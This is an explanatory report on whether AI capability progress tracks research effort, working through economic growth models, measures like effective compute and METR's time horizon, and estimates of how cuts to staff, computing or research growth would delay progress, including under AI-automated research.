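# Does AI progress track the amount of AI research, and what would slowing the research do?

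## What is being claimed, and how research and progress are measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since the early 2010s because developers have used ever more computing power and have learned, through research, to build better systems with the same amount. Some people who worry about the risks of advanced AI want its capabilities to grow more slowly, so that safety measures and laws have time to catch up. One way to try this is to restrict research or the resources it uses. How well that would work depends on how closely AI progress follows the amount of research.

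The question became pressing in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI companies, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says the leading companies may be close to automating AI research and asks the US government to support work on ways to pace it. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's maker, Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, was then partway through an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal research. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported in November.

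### Three claims

The claim that AI progress tracks research may mean only that the two have risen together. This version is the easiest to support but the least useful, because nearly everything that could drive AI progress has grown at the same time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Rising AI capability would correlate with any of these. Progress may also cause research to grow, since impressive results attract money that pays for researchers.

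A stronger claim is that more research causes faster progress. Evidence for it has to separate the effect of research from the effects of whatever grew alongside it. METR attempted this by comparing the growth of Anthropic's test scores before and after October 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the change. That is fairly direct evidence that extra help with research sped up progress at one company. It does not show how much progress would slow if the company lost half its staff or half its chips.

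The claim that matters to a policymaker is that a given cut in research would slow progress by a predictable amount. That amount depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If the elasticity of the pace of progress to the number of researchers is 1, halving the number of researchers halves the pace. If the elasticity is 0.2, the same cut slows progress by only about 13 per cent. More research causes faster progress in both cases, but the policy is much less effective in the second.

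An elasticity is also a less reliable guide to the effect of a large cut, because it describes small changes from the present mix of inputs. A company that lost researchers would try to replace them with computing or AI systems, and its success would depend on how well one input substitutes for another. Cunningham and colleagues cite one published attempt to estimate this for labour and computing, which they describe as inconclusive. They propose an experiment in which companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, but acknowledge that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Even good answers to that survey would describe expansion, and a cut might not have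 an equal and opposite effect, because a laboratory that lost half its researchers would still have every method they had found.

### What goes into research

A modern AI model is a program that can have billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly runs data through the program and adjusts those numbers to reduce its errors. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can get a better model without any new ideas by using more training compute, on a larger program or more data. Training compute is therefore an input to progress that is separate from research, and a company can increase it by buying more chips.

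Research changes the methods or the data so that the same training compute yields a better model. It uses people, computing for experiments and the labour of AI systems, and *research effort* is the combined amount of all three.

People think of changes, write the code, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Much of this work produces no improvement. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. METR interviewed two of its most active contributors and found that most of the effort had gone into ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

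*Experimental compute* is computing used to try out ideas, as distinct from the final training of a released model. Researchers can rarely work out from theory alone whether a change will help, so they train models with and without it and compare them. Small trials can mislead, so testing an idea properly can take many chips. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", in a remark quoted in a February 2026 essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. If so, a rule that restricted only final runs would have left most of that computing unrestricted.

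AI labour is research work that AI systems do, from writing code to running whole experiments. It requires *inference compute*, the computing used to run a trained model. With more inference compute, a company can run more copies of a model or let each copy work for longer, while a more capable model does better work with the same amount. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figure for the share itself, so it may have started from almost nothing. Unlike the other inputs, AI labour increases as AI progresses, because better models do better research, which may help to produce the next model sooner.

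Training, experimental and inference compute are different uses of computing, and a company can often move the same chips from one use to another. A shortage of chips would limit all three at once, which a shortage of people would not do directly.

Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort by averaging the growth rates of its inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. For example, if salaries made up a third of spending and staff grew by 10 per cent, while computing made up the rest and grew by 40 per cent, research effort would have grown by 30 per cent. This method works if companies divide their budgets so that the last dollar spent on each input adds about the same amount of progress. Outsiders do not know the spending shares or how many of a company's employees do research, and total headcount is a poor substitute for the number of researchers.

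### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

*Algorithmic efficiency* describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If a model takes 100 units of training compute to reach a certain test score, and researchers then find a method that reaches it with 50, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. A developer who adopts the method and still uses 100 units gets a model that would previously have taken 200.

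*Effective compute* expresses this as one quantity, training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In the example, it is 100 × 2 = 200. A method that halves the compute needed has the same effect as doubling compute. A developer who used this method and doubled the number of chips would reach 200 × 2 = 400.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a clean example because the hardware and the target stay fixed. The Decoder reported that contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 documented steps, between May 2024 and the time of METR's study. Cunningham and colleagues, using less exact data over a longer period, estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026.

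Better data raises algorithmic efficiency too, since a model that learns from well-chosen examples needs less computing to reach the same standard. One technique, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the case of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3 per cent of the computing used to train the original. (The saving looks less dramatic once one counts the computing that went into the teacher.)

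Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly outside controlled contests. Analysts estimate how much of the improvement in models came from extra training compute and attribute the rest to efficiency, much as economists measure productivity growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from economic growth. The remainder therefore also includes any error in the compute estimates and any gains from data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and a cut in research staff might not affect those gains.

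Some methods, called *scale-dependent improvements*, help more as training compute grows. The simple multiplication above assumes that a new method multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. If the factor grows with scale, measured efficiency can keep rising for years after the discovery, only because developers keep buying chips. Epoch AI argues that much of the measured gain may be of this sort. If so, cutting research would slow progress by less than the efficiency figures suggest, and cutting training compute would slow it by more.

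### Measures of progress

Counts of papers and patents cover the longest period, but they give a trivial paper the same weight as a breakthrough and leave out work that companies keep secret. The second omission is serious in AI, where "most research happens within the frontier labs", as the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post quoted by NDTV. Analysts sometimes use paper counts to measure research and sometimes to measure progress, but comparing the two requires a different measure for each.

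A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, such as a collection of mathematics questions or programming tasks. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, the score stops rising, even if models become able to solve harder problems. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years. Developers can also tune models to do well on a popular benchmark without improving them as much at other work.

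Epoch AI built the *Epoch Capabilities Index* because individual benchmarks stay useful for only a short time. Epoch AI says the index combines 41 benchmarks on one scale. Results from models tested on several benchmarks show which benchmarks are harder, and a model gets a higher score by doing well on those. A score means little by itself. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' fit across models implies that doubling training compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points.

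The index doesn't measure work that its benchmarks leave out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

METR's *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), measures AI progress in human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time each task took a person. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success. It measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works, which is usually much less. A model does not necessarily have an even chance on every task of that length. According to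 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third and always failed at another third.

The time horizon does not measure performance on messy work. Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. By May the tasks were also becoming too easy for the best models, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

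METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing a good test is part of AI research, so a rising time horizon on checkable tasks may overstate how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

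Because the time horizon has grown exponentially, it would still grow substantially if progress slowed by half. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. At half that pace, the horizon would double every eight months and grow almost threefold in a year.

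## What economic models of research predict when effort is cut

Economists have a standard model of how research effort produces technical progress, and they can use it to predict how much a cut in effort would delay that progress. Jones introduced the model in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) to correct earlier theories, which implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Industrial countries had added researchers for decades, but their growth rates had not risen to match. Several recent papers apply the model to AI, using algorithmic efficiency in place of the technology of a whole economy.

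### The model

In its AI version the model is a single equation:

new efficiency per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort, A is algorithmic efficiency and δ is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of efficiency, δ × R^λ ÷ A^β. This rate rises with research effort and falls as efficiency increases.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster improvements come when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice as many improvements in a year. Economists usually expect λ to be lower, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort produces 41 per cent more improvements.

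The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. Each idea can be found only once, and researchers tend to find the easy ones early. In AI, these included removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the percentage gain once efficiency has doubled.

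For growth to stay steady, the rise in R^λ has to offset the rise in A^β exactly. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of effort and the second at β times the growth rate of efficiency. Setting the two equal gives:

growth of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of effort

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, the percentage gain in efficiency that eventually follows a one per cent rise in effort. This result depends on the growth of effort, not its amount. A field with 2,000 researchers is ahead of a field with 1,000, but in the long run they improve at the same rate if their workforces grow by the same percentage each year.

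The formula also lets us estimate λ/β from two growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and research effort to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1. Some other estimates are higher and some are lower, but a ratio of 1 keeps examples simple.

### Three kinds of cut

The numbers below are calculated from the model and are not forecasts. In every row, effort and efficiency both triple every year until the cut, and efficiency starts at 1. λ and β are both 1 except in the last row.

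| Change in research effort | Efficiency after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Halved once, then tripling yearly again | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Growth rate halved | 2.5 | 5 | 9.4 |
| Frozen at the starting level | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Frozen, with λ = β = 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 |

After a single halving of research effort, efficiency eventually settles at half the level it would otherwise have reached. Since efficiency would have doubled every 7.6 months, it ends up permanently about 7.6 months behind. The delay builds gradually, reaching 4.4 months after one year and 6.4 after two. Whatever the values of λ and β, the final delay equals the time that effort takes to double, because halving effort sets research back by one doubling. The delay is therefore shorter when people and chips are being added faster.

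This assumes that effort resumes its growth from the lower level. Suppose instead that effort is halved for a year and then jumps back to its original path. Efficiency is 2 instead of 3 at the end of the cut, 8 instead of 9 a year later and 26 instead of 27 a year after that. The delay shrinks from 4.4 months to less than two weeks.

Such a jump is plausible if a company keeps buying chips during the cut. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose computing power quadruples every year and which normally uses half of it to improve its models. After a one-year pause, the company could follow its original path, a year late, with an eighth of its computing power. If it went back to using half, it would progress faster than before the pause and recover some of the lost year.

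If the growth rate of effort is halved, effort triples every two years instead of every year. In the long run, efficiency also triples every two years. This cut has less effect at first than the one-off halving and the same effect after two years, but the delay it causes keeps growing. Efficiency reaches 27 times its starting level after 4.8 years instead of three.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) apply the model with experimental compute as the only input to research, and assume that it grows in step with training compute. Halving the growth of both then halves the growth of METR's time horizon, after an adjustment that takes months. When they add research staff as a second input and leave its growth unchanged, time horizon growth falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth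 slows from about 2028, they found that AI would reach a one-month time horizon four years later than if past growth continued. The forecast leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research, and time horizons have since grown faster than the trend it was based on.

Freezing effort has the largest effect in the long run. With λ and β both 1, constant effort adds the same amount to efficiency each year, so the percentage gain shrinks. In the third year efficiency rises by 34 per cent, whereas without the freeze it would have tripled.

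With both exponents at 0.5, however, efficiency reaches 7 after three years instead of 4.3. The two versions fit the past equally well, because we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from a record of steady growth. Analysts who agree about the returns to research could therefore disagree about what a freeze would do. To settle this, they would need to see how efficiency responded to sharp changes in the growth of effort, which are rare.

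### Cutting staff alone

A rule that cut the number of researchers would not cut research effort by the same proportion, because the computing would still be there. The simplest way to combine the two inputs is to multiply them, each raised to a power equal to its elasticity, for which its share of research spending can again stand in. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts salaries at about a third of the cost of training models, which gives:

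R = people^(1/3) × computing^(2/3)

Halving the staff then reduces effort by 21 per cent. Effort that triples every year makes up that loss in about 2.5 months, so the cut causes a permanent delay of that length. The delay depends heavily on labour's share. Whitfill and colleagues use 0.67 for OpenAI, and with that share the same cut causes a delay of about five months.

A hiring freeze slows progress more than a single round of layoffs. If staff numbers stay constant while computing triples every year, effort grows about 2.1-fold a year, and efficiency reaches 13 after three years instead of 27.

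All this assumes that people and computing can replace each other fairly smoothly. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage by which a cost-minimising company would change the ratio of two inputs if their relative price changed by one per cent. The formula above has a σ of 1. At a σ of 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as they would if every experiment needed a set number of researcher-hours. Halving the staff would then leave half of the experimental chips idle and halve effort, so the delay would be 7.6 months instead of 2.5.

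Between these cases, a σ of 0.5 gives a delay of 3.1 months, so for moderate cuts the ease of substitution seems to matter little unless substitution is nearly impossible. It matters more for deep cuts, because a company can make up for only some of the missing people by running more experiments. If 90 per cent of the staff left, the delay would be about eight months at a σ of 1, 15 months at 0.5 and 25 months at 0.

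The calculation for fixed proportions also assumes that the company starts with just enough researchers to keep its chips busy. If it had more, losing the surplus would not slow research, and any slowdown would come from the cut in computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ and found either strong substitution or almost none, depending on whether they accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

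### When better AI adds to research effort

So far, research effort has come from outside the model. Once AI systems do some of the research, progress itself adds to effort. Let φ (phi) be the percentage by which research effort rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by one per cent and the numbers of people and chips stay the same. A one per cent gain in efficiency then has two effects on the growth rate. It lowers it by β per cent, because the next idea is harder to find, and raises it by λ × φ per cent, because there is more effort to look for it. Progress speeds up without any growth in people or computing if the second effect is larger:

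(λ ÷ β) × φ > 1

Cunningham and colleagues split φ into two effects, that of efficiency on capability and that of capability on research effort. They calculate that, if returns to research are 1, acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. In September 2026 they judged that AI was not yet adding that much to research effort, though its contribution was rising.

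If AI does all the research and the amount of computing is fixed, φ is 1 in the simplest case, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The condition then reduces to λ/β > 1, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains. Epoch AI adds that this overstates the case for acceleration if research also needs experiments that do not require less computing as software improves.

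Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and the third doubling takes 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, they need 1.5 months, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. By this arithmetic, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, but physical limits would stop it first.

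Progress can be fast on either side of the threshold. Eth and Davidson also work out a case in which the returns to research are 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, yet AI software improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

The effect of a cut depends on whether it comes below or above the threshold. Below it, the loop makes a one-off cut more effective, because slower progress also means less help from AI. Suppose that effort still triples every year, λ and β are 1, and φ is 0.5, so that AI accounts for half of the growth in effort. Halving people and computing together would eventually put efficiency about 15 months behind, twice the delay without the loop. Freezing both would still slow progress, but by less than it would without the loop, because AI would keep adding effort. After three years, efficiency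 would reach 7 times its starting level instead of 4.3 times.

Above the threshold, a freeze no longer makes progress slow down. A one-off cut still delays progress, but the delay is shorter the later the cut comes. In Eth and Davidson's accelerating example, halving the chips at the start would double the time each doubling takes and stretch the total from eight months to 16. The same cut would add 4.5 months after two doublings and about 2.5 months after four. Progress also speeds up in Gan's scenario, which covers the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The upper half of that range takes only the last three months. The scenario rests on the judgments of one forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and on illustrative parameters, so its dates are not evidence about when a cut would come too late.

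The condition does not depend on the number of people or chips, so a one-off cut cannot move research back below the threshold unless it also reduces φ. A cut might reduce φ if experiments became the bottleneck, because more AI labour would then add little. A limit on experimental compute could have this effect, while a cut in human staff would give companies a stronger reason to automate.

A model that holds computing fixed also leaves out the money that AI earns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and five per cent of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. A policy that stopped companies from spending revenue on chips would weaken this loop even if it did not restrict their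 research.

### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Treating research effort as one quantity implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible: it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much research a unit of inference compute produces on them. (This is not algorithmic efficiency, which concerns training.)

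Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever more cheaply, and the tasks that still need people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, with no increase in the supply of AI labour. The two conditions are:

λ × η > β and λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

When AI technology improves by one per cent, efficiency rises by η (eta) per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ (mu) per cent. The parameter σ (sigma) is how easily doing more of one task makes up for neglecting another. The higher σ is, the less capability has to improve.

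Each condition holds if its left-hand side divided by its right, called the return, exceeds 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli compares growth of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold and gets a return of 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizon and the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people. After removing the part of the horizon's growth due to more computing, the return is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of simulations that drew the inputs from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli does not regard the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak.

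The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, and Tadepalli concludes that a policymaker who wants to slow AI should target efficiency first. At the central estimate, lowering that return by about six per cent would prevent self-sustaining acceleration, but at the top of the range it would have to fall by 60 per cent. Efficiency gains also make AI cheaper to use, so capping them would restrict useful innovation.

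The model does not include computing for experiments, so it is a poor guide to the effects of limits on that computing. It also never reaches full automation, and it represents an AI with better research judgment than any human only as a more efficient AI.

### What the models leave out

All these calculations assume that λ and β stay constant. Eth and Davidson defend the form of the relationship with evidence from other technologies, such as solar panels, whose costs have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect and that being wrong about the form could overturn their analysis. Even if the form is right, a value of λ estimated while companies were hiring people may not hold for a sudden increase in AI labour. Some research steps have to wait for the results of others, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints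 could delay a technological singularity* raises this kind of problem.

The equation also leaves open whether R is one company's research effort or the whole field's. If developers learn from each other's papers and products, R is the whole field's effort, and halving one company's research would reduce it by much less than half. The delays calculated above would then apply only to a cut that covered every developer.

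For a policymaker, the largest omission from these examples is training compute. The examples cover only algorithmic efficiency, which combines with training compute to give effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its past rate of about 4.5-fold a year while efficiency triples, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and each cut in research causes a shorter delay. The permanent delay from halving research effort falls from 7.6 months to 3.2, and the delay from halving staff falls from 2.5 months to about one. After a three-year freeze on research effort, efficiency would be 20 months behind, but effective compute only 8.5. These figures do not apply to a chip shortage, which would also slow the growth of training compute.

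This arithmetic ignores improvements whose benefit depends on the amount of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. New methods then help only while there is enough training compute to use them, so if training compute stopped growing, capability would level off even if research continued. But they suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because companies kept paying for larger runs. If training compute were limited for a long time, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs.

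## The long record of papers, researchers and benchmark scores

Predicting what a cut in research would do requires measuring how progress has responded to research in the past. The longest records cover about fifty years and are mostly counts of people employed, computers bought, and papers and patents published. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) combined these counts with benchmark scores in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* and found that one simple formula fits them all fairly well.

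### Fifty years of inputs and outputs

The formula's two inputs are the stock of computing power in the US economy and the number of computer systems analysts and computer scientists working in the US. To estimate the stock of computing power, Douglas and Verstyuk divided official figures for investment in computers by the price of computing power, added up the purchases over the years and subtracted depreciation. Almost all the growth in this stock came from falling prices, because spending rose much more slowly. Many of the people and computers counted had nothing to do with AI. The method still works if AI's share of each stayed constant, but that assumption is doubtful.

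The outputs are the yearly number of AI papers, the number of AI patents, scores on three well-known tests, and an index of many tests. In the three tests, programs predict words in English text, classify photographs and play chess. The index covers 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset from Papers With Code, a database of machine-learning results, but only 1,106 of these pairs had ten or more results. The index rises when a model beats the previous best score, with more weight on tests that many researchers attempt. It also rises when researchers introduce new tests, so some of its growth reflects research activity rather than better models.

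The formula is:

output = A × computing^0.20 × people^0.80

A is a measure of productivity, which also converts the units. The exponents are elasticities.

Douglas and Verstyuk took these exponents from income shares in the US scientific research and development industry, where payroll made up about 80 per cent of value added in 2017, which left 20 per cent for computing. (In the whole US economy, the share left after payroll is about 45 per cent.) Estimating the exponents from the record itself would have been unreliable, because managers hire people and buy equipment when they see research going well. For each output, they fitted only one number to the data, the average of A, which moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its slope.

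| Output | Observations | Fit (R², where 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| AI papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Chess ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| Index of benchmarks | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image classification | 12 | 0.66 |

The main result is that computing power doubled about every two years, while the number of papers and patents doubled about every ten. With an exponent of 0.20, each doubling of computing power raises the number of papers and patents by only 15 per cent, because 2^0.20 is about 1.15. That number therefore takes five doublings of computing power, or ten years, to double.

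This calculation leaves out growth in the workforce. If the workforce grew by three per cent a year, for example, output would double every 7.5 years instead of every ten. Computing would add about seven per cent a year to output and people about 2.4 per cent, so computing would have driven most of the growth. But halving the number of people would reduce output by 43 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for halving the computing.

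These last two figures depend on payroll's share of costs across a whole research industry, most of which does not work on AI. If salaries are a third of costs, the share that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the order reverses, and halving the computing cuts output by 37 per cent while halving the people cuts it by 21 per cent.

### Benchmark scores grew faster than paper counts

The benchmark measures doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. An index growing at that rate would rise ten- to 16-fold over a decade in which the number of papers doubled, so paper counts are a poor gauge of capability. The size of this gap is less certain than its direction, because the index's growth rate depends on how its designers weighted the tests. Patent counts grew at a similar rate to papers over the whole period, but since 2012 they have grown as fast as the benchmarks.

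Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that benchmark progress was faster than the formula predicted because AI took a growing share of all computing. As a rough sign of this, they note that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was equivalent to 3 per cent of total US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022. They also cite an estimate that the training compute of milestone models doubled every six months over the same years. With an exponent of 0.20, that would double output every 2.5 years, which is close to the benchmark record but would worsen the fit to paper counts.

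A larger exponent on computing would explain the benchmark scores about as well. If the exponent were two thirds, output would double every three years when computing doubled every two. The record does not show which explanation is right, although they have different implications for how much a shortage of chips would matter.

Experiments on individual models provide a partial check. When developers hold the method fixed and vary only training compute, performance typically rises with an exponent between 0.05 and 0.15, not far from 0.20. Douglas and Verstyuk think the similarity supports their formula, though they admit that the two numbers need not agree. The experiments leave out the discovery of new methods, which is the part of progress that research is supposed to produce.

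The formula is also unsuitable for predicting how a cut would affect capability. It ties this year's output to this year's inputs, which makes sense for papers because a field with fewer researchers will probably publish less. But a benchmark record does not fall when researchers leave. If both inputs shrank, the formula would predict that the best models got worse unless A rose. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge this problem. Jones's model avoids it because research effort determines how much efficiency the field adds to what it already has.

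### Why two rising series correlate

If the number of AI papers doubled every ten years and pet food sales doubled every fifteen, both would be straight lines on a logarithmic scale, and two rising straight lines correlate perfectly. Fifty years of such data would show only that both had grown.

Douglas and Verstyuk have somewhat better evidence than this, because they fixed the slope in advance and it turned out roughly right for papers. But their formula also has an R² of 0.73 for an index that grew at least three times as fast as papers, so a good fit does not guarantee that even the growth rate is right. They call several decades of annual figures a small sample because each year closely resembles the one before.

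The same record would appear if research caused progress, if progress attracted money for research, or if cheaper chips caused both. Only departures from the trend can distinguish these explanations. If research causes progress, a sudden drop in research should slow progress. The evidence is best when the drop is unrelated to the field's prospects, as when a government cuts its whole science budget. METR's comparison of Anthropic's models before and after October 2025 relied on a break of this kind, but with a rise instead of a drop.

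Timing can also help show whether research causes progress. Research should change before progress does if it is the cause, and afterwards if funders are responding to results. The order is not conclusive, because investors may fund research when they expect a breakthrough that was coming anyway.

Analysts can also compare countries or subfields that added researchers at different rates in the same years. Anything that affected all of them equally, such as the price of chips, cannot explain the differences between them. However, methods spread across borders, so a country that cut its research could still benefit from work done elsewhere, and the comparison would understate the effect of a worldwide cut.

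Douglas and Verstyuk date the so-called AI winters, when research ran into obstacles and funding fell, to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, and report that neither period looks unusual in their framework. This is weak evidence that funding did not matter. Before 2000 their series have only one observation every ten years, so the whole first winter falls between two observations. Their inputs are also too broad to show a cut in AI funding, because the general stock of computing and the number of computer scientists kept growing. Even a visible dip would be hard to interpret, since funders withdrew partly because they were disappointed with progress.

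### Steady progress from ever more researchers

The lack of a correlation can mislead too. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a regularity known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that achieving this doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In Jones's model, the pace held steady because the growth in research effort was just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Someone who compared only the number of researchers with the pace of progress might wrongly conclude that research made no difference.

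Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, which gives the number of researchers a budget could hire if it all went on wages. They then divided the rate of progress by that number to get research productivity, and found it falling in most of the fields they examined. The number of researchers had to grow almost 24-fold to keep corn and soybean yields improving at the same pace, and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Across 15,000 US companies, research productivity fell by nine per cent a year. At that rate, the same growth takes about 15 times as many researchers as it did thirty years earlier.

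There are exceptions. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this literature from What's New Under the Sun, points out that research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant for long periods while yields grew as steadily as before. In medicine, constant effort sometimes produced constant or even increasing gains, mostly before 1990. A freeze in research therefore need not slow progress at once, even in fields where effort eventually has to rise.

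One objection is that researchers have turned to goals that these measures leave out. Plant breeders, for instance, also work on resistance to pests and drought, which may add little to yields in a good year. What's New Under the Sun replies that the shift would have to be implausibly large. Research on corn has grown six- to 20-fold, so the share devoted to yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 per cent for productivity to stay constant.

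Another objection is that a cook who invents one recipe a year adds a smaller percentage to the collection each time, even though inventing recipes has not become harder. Jones's model already covers this case, with β equal to 1.

The review also describes a 2020 master's thesis by Besiroglu that applied a similar test to machine learning. Besiroglu compared the number of different authors publishing in each area with progress on benchmarks, including 56 measures for computer vision. The number of computer vision researchers grew about tenfold, but the rate of improvement did not visibly increase. Results were similar for work on language and on networks of linked data. The finding agrees with Bloom and colleagues, but benchmark scores flatten near their maximum, which exaggerates the decline in progress per researcher. Author counts also leave out the computing that each researcher uses.

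### More papers and slower turnover of ideas

A larger field may even make worse use of new ideas if they have to compete for attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many. AI was among the ten largest subjects they examined individually.

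Chu and Evans found that the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year when the field published more papers. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. They also scored papers for disruption, with a positive score meaning that later authors tend to cite a paper without citing the work it built on. The share of new papers with a positive score was 49 per cent in the smaller fields and 13 per cent in the largest.

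They propose two mechanisms. The first is that readers with too many papers to assess rely on famous ones to make sense of the rest, so authors present their own work as an extension of the famous papers. The second is that new ideas arrive too quickly for any one of them to hold attention long enough to spread through the field.

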